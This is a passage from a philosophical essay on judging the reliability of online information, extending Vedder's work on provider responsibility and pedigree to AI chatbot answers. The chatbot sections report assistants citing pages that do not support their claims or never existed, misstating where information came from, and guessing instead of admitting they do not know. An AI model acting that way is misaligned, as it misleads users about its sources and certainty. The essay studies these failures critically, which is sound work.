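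Vedder regards the difficulty of checking as largely technical and financial, and says that people take it too seriously. But his own condition about burdens supports a duty to deal with complaints much better than a duty to inspect everything. A provider with 100,000 pages that spent one minute on each would need about 1,670 hours to read them all once, and by then many would have changed. Reading a complaint and looking at one page might take an hour.

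Vedder expects three objections. One is that businesses have no moral duties beyond making a profit, a view people often attribute to the economist Milton Friedman. Vedder replies that Friedman did expect businesses to avoid harm, and that profiting from a risk to others is a further reason for responsibility. Another is that a provider is an organisation, one of many in a chain, and not a person. Vedder answers that people blame organisations all the time and that organisations change their behaviour as a result.

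Vedder finds the last objection the most appealing. For a follower of Kant, blame should respond to what an agent has done and what kind of agent it is, so it seems unfair to use blame to prevent future harm. He replies that his account still requires a causal contribution, so the burden falls only on those who helped cause the harm. He adds that most people, when asked why they hold anyone responsible, mention deterrence and learning. But the fact that people mix the two outlooks does not show that the outlooks are compatible.

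### How strict is Vedder's strict liability?

Vedder compares this responsibility to strict liability, the legal rule that someone can be liable for harm without being at fault. A company that uses explosives may have to pay for a neighbour's broken windows however careful it was. For providers, too, Vedder cares less about guilt than about preventing or compensating harm. He says only that if providers have moral responsibilities for other people's content, those responsibilities are of this kind.

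Vedder's comparison with strict liability is somewhat misleading. He says that his version differs from the legal one in still requiring a causal link, but lawyers generally understand strict liability as dropping fault and keeping causation. He also keeps the condition about voluntary ignorance, which is close to a test of negligence. If a provider answers every complaint within an hour, but a patient is harmed by following a page's advice before anyone has complained, strict liability would require the provider to pay. "Can implies ought" would not, because the provider could not have found the page at a reasonable cost. Vedder's argument supports a duty of care, but he would need a separate argument to show that careful providers should pay as well.

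It also fits some kinds of content better than others. Vedder's examples are mostly racist material, slander, drug sales and plagiarism, though he mentions baseless stories about AIDS and cancer. He says that it takes little special competence to see where material could be harmful. That is plausible for a racist slogan but not for a recommended dose that is twice what it should be. Vedder's account of reliability starts from the fact that most people can't judge such things, and a provider's employee is in much the same position as the patient.

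The American computer ethicist Deborah Johnson had taken a different view in *Computer Ethics* (1994), writing about organisations that ran electronic bulletin boards. As Vedder reports it, Johnson agreed that only strict liability fitted them, but considered it purely a matter of law and opposed applying it because it could conflict with freedom of information. Vedder accepts this objection in many cases, but not as a general rule. He also thinks Johnson separates law from morality too sharply, under the influence of the Kantian link between responsibility and guilt.

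Vedder does not rebut Johnson's main reason, the argument from free speech and privacy. In a footnote, he calls it "in large part defensible" and says that he has no room to discuss it. A provider that fears blame may remove anything someone complains about, including the nurse's true report about the hospital. In a related paper, *Fading Barriers to Potentially Harmful Information*, Vedder rejects the idea that the internet is a zone of complete free expression, but one can reject that idea and still worry about a provider that deletes too much.

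### Why the law is a poor remedy

Maurice Schellekens and Corien Prins, two legal scholars at Tilburg, conclude in *Unreliable information on the internet* that liability law is an inadequate remedy for unreliable information. Part of the reason is that information can pass through a long chain of organisations in several countries before it reaches a reader (Prins and Schellekens 2005). A Dutch patient harmed by a page written in Peru and stored in the United States would first have to work out whom to sue, and where.

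According to Prins and Schellekens, providers and others also hold back from checking quality because they could become liable if they announce how they filter information. They had already written about this effect on health information in *The Chilling-Effect of Liability Law on Initiatives to Enhance the Reliability* (2004). A provider that advertises such checks takes on more legal risk than one that never checks, because a lawyer can quote its promise if it misses a bad medical page. This is a problem for Vedder if people turn the moral responsibility he describes into a legal one, because the law could then punish the behaviour he wants. Fear of liability might also explain why quality marks came with so many disclaimers.

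Schellekens and Prins put more hope in self-regulation, including trust marks, though they grant that it has problems with enforcement and legitimacy. HON, for example, could withdraw its seal from a site but had no power over sites that never applied. Schellekens and Prins value self-regulation partly because it lets people test criteria of reliability before lawmakers turn any of them into legal norms. Even if a scheme fails, they argue, the discussion about it may help social norms to develop. On that view, HON's work may still have been useful even though it closed.

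### Spreading the responsibility

By 2009 Vedder had moved away from asking which single group should answer for the harm. He and Custers divide the life of a technology into research and development, production, and introduction into the market and society, and they argue that responsibility should extend across all three phases.

They also separate the responsibility to identify a problem from the responsibility to act on it. An engineer may be the first to see that making a device will pollute a river, while an environmental organisation is much better able to do something about it. The engineer's duty is then to notice the risk and report it. The idea resembles "can implies ought", since people's knowledge and abilities determine their duties, but it now applies to everyone involved, including funders, companies, governments and consumer organisations.

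Vedder and Custers direct this partly against value-sensitive design, an approach that asks designers to build moral values into a technology from the start. They don't object to that, but they think the focus on design distracts from everyone other than the designers, and that nobody can foresee all the consequences at the design stage. For the same reason they criticise a Bush administration plan to limit liability to risks foreseeable at the time of design.

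Concentrating responsibility on one group also makes it easy for others to pass it on. Engineers say they only build things, and users say they only use things as intended. Vedder and Custers therefore want responsibilities to overlap, so that someone is in charge of every part of the process, and they want all the parties to talk to each other throughout. These talks may lead to a technical solution, such as an easier-to-use system, or show that users need educating.

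A well-known drawback of overlapping responsibilities is that everyone may wait for someone else to act. Vedder and Custers answer that one party's duty never cancels another's. That is a good reply to an engineer who uses other people's duties as an excuse, but it doesn't settle who should act first or who should pay. If a search engine leads a patient to a page with a wrong dose, the page's author, the hosting company, the search engine and the health ministry could all have done something about it. On the 2009 account, all four may share the responsibility, which leaves the patient unsure whom to contact.

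## Judging the reliability of answers written by AI

In 2001 Vedder remarked that individuals were losing influence over the supply of online information while "intelligent systems" were gaining it. He gave this shift as one reason readers lack clues about where information comes from. He gave no examples of such systems and may have been thinking of search engines. The remark fits chatbots better, because a chatbot writes the answer itself instead of pointing to a page somebody else wrote.

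Vedder later wrote about algorithms, but mostly about fairness and the law. Between 2017 and 2019 he wrote about accountability for algorithms and why transparency does not solve the social problems of machine learning. His titles at KU Leuven from 2020 to 2023 include work on equality in algorithmic decisions and on machine learning in food safety. None of these titles mentions chatbots or the 2003 distinctions, so applying those distinctions to AI answers extends Vedder's work, and he might not agree with the results.

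### What happens to pedigree inside a chatbot

Suppose the patient who lost the leaflet asks a chatbot for the maximum dose instead of looking for a web page.

The chatbot runs on a language model, which developers train on a huge collection of documents. During training, a program repeatedly adjusts billions of numbers in the model to make it better at predicting the next piece of text. The collection might include the hospital's page, the stranger's page with the invented limit of 6 grams, a medical journal and a forum. All of these sources change the same numbers, and the finished model normally has no record linking "3 grams" to the pharmacist. Developers can still take pedigree into account, for instance by leaving out bad sites or paying doctors to rate the model's answers. These steps may well improve the answers, but the patient can't see them.

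Many chatbots also search the web and add passages from the results to the model's input. This restores some information about pedigree, because every passage has a web address. But a program chooses the passages, and it may choose badly. In the EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study of answers about the news, reviewers at the Finnish broadcaster Yle complained that chatbots put personal blogs next to established news organisations without indicating that they differ in credibility.

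The model then produces the answer from a mixture of the passages and what it learned in training. If the pharmacist wrote that the limit was for adults, the answer may omit that condition and still read just as smoothly. Readers could take bad spelling on a web page as a weak warning, but a chatbot's answer seldom contains even that sign.

Finally, the answer may link to a page that gives a different dose, or no dose at all. The patient will probably read the link like a footnote and assume that the dose in the answer came from that page.

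That leaves the patient with the company's name, the tone and the links as indicators. The tone is almost useless, because right and wrong answers sound much the same. The patient may be able to infer something about the product in general from the company's name, but no pharmacist at the company has approved this dose. Only the links lead to sources with pedigree in the older sense.

Luis Jiménez of the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, complained that AI companies make bylines and editorial principles invisible to audiences, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

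### Do the links support the answers?

The EBU and BBC study is the best evidence on this. In late May and early June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of four AI assistants the same 30 questions, such as "Is Türkiye in the EU?" They told the assistants to use each broadcaster's own material where possible. Journalists rated 2,709 answers on criteria including accuracy, sourcing, context and the separation of fact from opinion. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers and a significant sourcing problem in 31%.

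| Assistant | Answers with any significant problem | Answers with a significant sourcing problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

Sourcing problems included missing links and false statements about where the information came from, as well as links to pages that lacked the claim, so the 31% is not the share of links that fail. An accurate answer with no link could also count towards the 45%, so the title of the EBU's press release, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), is a bit too strong.

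The assistants differed far more in sourcing than in accuracy. Each had significant accuracy problems in 18% to 22% of its answers, but Gemini had sourcing problems nearly five times as often as Perplexity. Four assistants are too few to prove much, but a reader who chose among them by the quality of their citations would not have gotten much more accurate answers.

Gemini's bad result may partly come from the way the broadcasters worded their questions. In 54% of its answers, Gemini credited a source with a phrase like "according to RTVE" but linked to a different site or gave no link. The EBU and BBC suspect that the instruction to use a particular broadcaster's material led to this. People who ask without such an instruction might see this problem less often.

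Reviewers at Yle used the term "ceremonial citations" for links that don't support the text. Perplexity's answer to a Belgian question about the Gulf of America listed nine pages from the broadcaster VRT but referred to only three of them. One of the others was a 2012 article about a mumps outbreak. Some links led to pages that had never existed, and the Norwegian broadcaster NRK worried that readers would think it had quietly removed its coverage.

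A genuine link to a respected source can also mislead. One Copilot answer stated that a bird flu vaccine trial "is underway in Oxford" and cited a BBC article from 2006. The article was presumably right when it came out, and the BBC's pedigree is good. A reader who checked only the name of the source would have missed the mistake, which was clear from the article's date.

The journalists worked for the organisations whose material they were checking, and those organisations want more control over how AI companies use it, so they may have rated the answers harshly. The assistants tested are also out of date by now. The share of the BBC's answers with significant problems had already fallen from 51% in its first round of tests, in December 2024, to 37% in this one, although the BBC had switched from paid to free versions of three of the four assistants.

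### Do people trust the answers?

In *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, Everett, Claessens and colleagues distinguish between trustworthiness, trust and trusting behaviour. The broadcasters' journalists measured something close to trustworthiness. Survey respondents report their trust, and a person who acts on an answer without opening the links shows trusting behaviour.

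*AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) describes a survey that Simon and two colleagues carried out in nine countries. Of the people who used AI to answer factual questions, 75% trusted the answers. But when asked why they used AI, only 21% said that it gave them more reliable information than other sources, while 64% chose speed and ease.

Trust is much lower in the population as a whole. A fifth of people worldwide trust answers from AI chatbots, but only 6% of people in Britain do, according to Press Gazette's summary of the *Digital News Report 2026*. This is consistent with the 75%, since people who distrust chatbots probably don't ask them many questions. The results also depend heavily on the wording of the question. In research the BBC published in 2025, just over a third of British adults said they completely trusted AI to summarise information accurately.

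Many people don't check the sources of AI answers. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) found that, in 2025, a third of those who saw AI answers in search results said they consistently clicked through to the sources, and 28% said they rarely or never did. In *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, Reeves (2026) reports that one in four ChatGPT users say they click through. Fewer people may actually do so, because these figures are self-reported, and the people in Heidelberg who said they looked at a website's source mostly didn't do so in the laboratory.

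The sources an AI answer cites seem to affect how much people trust it, even when they don't open the links. In *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands* (2026), Reeves reports a survey in which people's trust in an AI answer depended on the news brands it cited. Reeves was writing in a trade magazine for the news industry, which has an interest in that result. If the result is right, citing a newspaper makes an answer more credible whether or not the newspaper's article supports it. The newspaper can also lose trust, since 42% of adults in the BBC's research said they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its work contained errors.

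### How often models guess

Readers could judge a chatbot's answers much better if it admitted when it lacked the information. In the EBU and BBC study, the assistants declined to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions. To explain this, the EBU and BBC cite researchers at OpenAI, who argue that the usual training and tests reward guessing. On a test, a guess is sometimes right by luck, while "I don't know" earns nothing.

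Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures this habit with factual questions on a broad range of topics. It calculates how often a model gave a wrong answer instead of declining, as a share of the questions it failed to answer correctly. The rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest effort setting, according to the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper model from the same company, did slightly better at 55%.

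Suppose that GPT-6.2 Astra, with its rate of 59%, and an imaginary model with a rate of only 4% each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly. Of the remaining 30, GPT-6.2 Astra answers about 18 wrongly and declines 12, so about 20% of the answers it gives are wrong. The imaginary model answers about one wrongly and declines 29, so about 1.7% of its answers are wrong. A patient who asks about a dose has much better grounds for accepting the imaginary model's answer, although both models got the same number of questions right.

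A low guessing rate isn't enough, since a model that declined every question would score 0%. If the second model answered only 50 questions correctly, it would give 2 wrong answers and decline 48. Under 4% of its answers would be wrong, but the patient would often have to look elsewhere. Declining that often is clearly better when the question is about a dose, but it may not be in a pub quiz.

A company's name is a poor guide to how reliable its AI's answers are. Google's Gemini had by far the worst sourcing in the broadcasters' 2025 study. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, reports that a little over a year later a new Gemini model matched OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the firm's overall index, partly because it hallucinated less.

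### Is a measured track record a kind of pedigree?

Vedder counted a source's history among the reasons people find it credible. An AI's error rate therefore looks at first like a pedigree criterion, since it describes the source and doesn't depend on the content of any particular answer.

But unlike pedigree in Vedder's sense, an error rate does not depend on recognition by others. If everyone stopped listening to Artificial Analysis, GPT-6.2 Astra would still guess as often as before. In that respect an error rate is more like the evidence from a drug trial. It seems best to treat a measured track record as a third kind of criterion, which concerns the source, as pedigree does, but rests on evidence, as content criteria do.

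Most readers have never seen the test questions and accept the 59% because they trust the testing firm, so their belief in the rate relies on pedigree. The rate itself is still not a form of pedigree. Patients accept the results of drug trials in the same way, and those results are not pedigree either.

Tests also solve a problem with ordinary track records, which can form only if people discover the errors. A tester has the correct answers in advance and notices every mistake, but this works only where somebody already knows the answer. *Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?*, a philosophy paper about using AI against misinformation, describes the circular problem that arises where nobody does. To know that a selection process is reliable, its designers must know that it picked out real misinformation, and to know that, they need a reliable process. A chatbot's record on settled facts may therefore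 reveal little about how it handles a disputed treatment.

A model with a low average error rate across many topics might still be bad at children's doses. A family doctor can also build up a reputation over thirty years, but companies replace their models every few months, and the record of one version, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, does not carry over to the next.

### A content criterion that machines can apply

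Most readers cannot apply content criteria themselves, but in mathematics computers can now apply one of them on the reader's behalf.

Mathematicians and AI systems can use the programming language Lean to write proofs in enough detail for a small program to confirm that every step follows from earlier ones. The check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof, so a reader who can't follow the argument no longer has to rely on the author's reputation.

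People still have to check that the formal statement means the same as the theorem the author announces, because the checking program would accept a correct proof of the wrong statement. The reader also relies on the program itself, but that means trusting one fairly small program that many experts have examined, rather than a new author each time.

Human readers have to check a proof written in ordinary mathematical prose, and they can overlook mistakes such as a plus sign that should be a minus sign. A program like Lean catches this kind of mistake.

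Nobody can prove a maximum dose in this way, because it depends on trials, not axioms. But a program can do smaller checks, such as multiplying tablets by doses and comparing the total with the stated limit. It can also search a linked page for the words that an answer puts in quotation marks. In the broadcasters' study, journalists found significant problems with quotations in 12% of the 1,053 answers that contained any, and a plain text search would have caught the invented ones. Checking whether a page supports a paraphrase is harder, and an AI system that did it would need its own track record.

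### Labels and provenance records

An AI label marks a text or picture as produced by software. A provenance record is more detailed data attached to a file, showing which device or program made it and how people have changed it since. AI labels are already common. In the survey that Simon describes, 24% of people had seen one in the previous week.

Both show where something came from but not whether it is right. A label saying that AI wrote a text would be true whether the dose in it was correct or dangerous. The stranger who invented a limit of 6 grams without AI would need no label. If readers come to doubt labelled texts, they may start to trust unlabelled ones, including the stranger's.

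Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious, and to put machine-readable marks on the text, images, sound and video their systems generate. Anyone who publishes AI-written text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI wrote it. The Act set these duties to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving providers of systems already on the market more time to add the marks.

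The Act lets a publisher leave out the disclosure if a human has reviewed the text and a person or organisation takes editorial responsibility for it. This exception is more interesting for Vedder's purposes than the rule, because it in effect accepts pedigree in place of a label. That seems sensible, since a responsible editor gives readers a better reason to believe a text than knowing whether a machine wrote it. But the exception does little for the patient using a chatbot, who already knows that a machine wrote the answer and has no editor to turn to.

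### Can one trust a chatbot, or only rely on it?

Some philosophers think that "trust" is the wrong word for what people do with a chatbot. Pettit (2004) draws the distinction they need, between reliance and trust, in *Trust, Reliance and the Internet*. To rely on something is to act on a confident belief about how it will behave, as people do with a bridge or a clock. To trust someone, in Pettit's sense, is to show them that one is relying on them and to expect this to give them an extra reason not to let one down. The washerwomen of Königsberg could rely on Kant to take his walk at the same time each day without trusting him to do it.

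Pettit gives two explanations of why showing reliance can work. The other person may be loyal, kind or prudent, or may want to be well thought of. A chatbot does not obviously have any such virtue or desire. A patient could type "I'm trusting you with this", and the words might change the answer, since they are part of the model's input. But that would be no reason to think that the chatbot cared about the patient's good opinion, so on this view the patient can only rely on the chatbot, not trust it.

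C. Thi Nguyen takes the other side in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* (2022). Nguyen says that to trust something is to rely on it and stop asking whether it is reliable, as a climber does with a rope. People can trust objects in this sense, and Nguyen thinks many already trust search engines. Someone who follows a chatbot's advice on a dose without questioning it would be trusting it too. This account fits the way people talk, and it explains the danger better than Pettit's does, because a person who has stopped asking questions won't notice when the answers get worse.

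The dispute matters less for Vedder's distinctions than it might seem to, because pedigree criteria were always mainly about whom to rely on. For Pettit, someone who goes to a doctor because they believe the doctor is competent is relying on the doctor rather than trusting them. The patient who read the pharmacist's page was also only relying on the pharmacist, who didn't know that the patient existed. Pedigree criteria can therefore still apply to a chatbot, even though it can't care about its readers.

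AI authorship affects who is responsible for an answer. A pharmacist who publishes a wrong dose can lose their licence and reputation, and their fear of this is one reason to believe them. A chatbot faces no such loss, but the company that makes it does. A patient who wants someone with a motive to get the dose right therefore has to rely on the company, which has probably never seen the answer.
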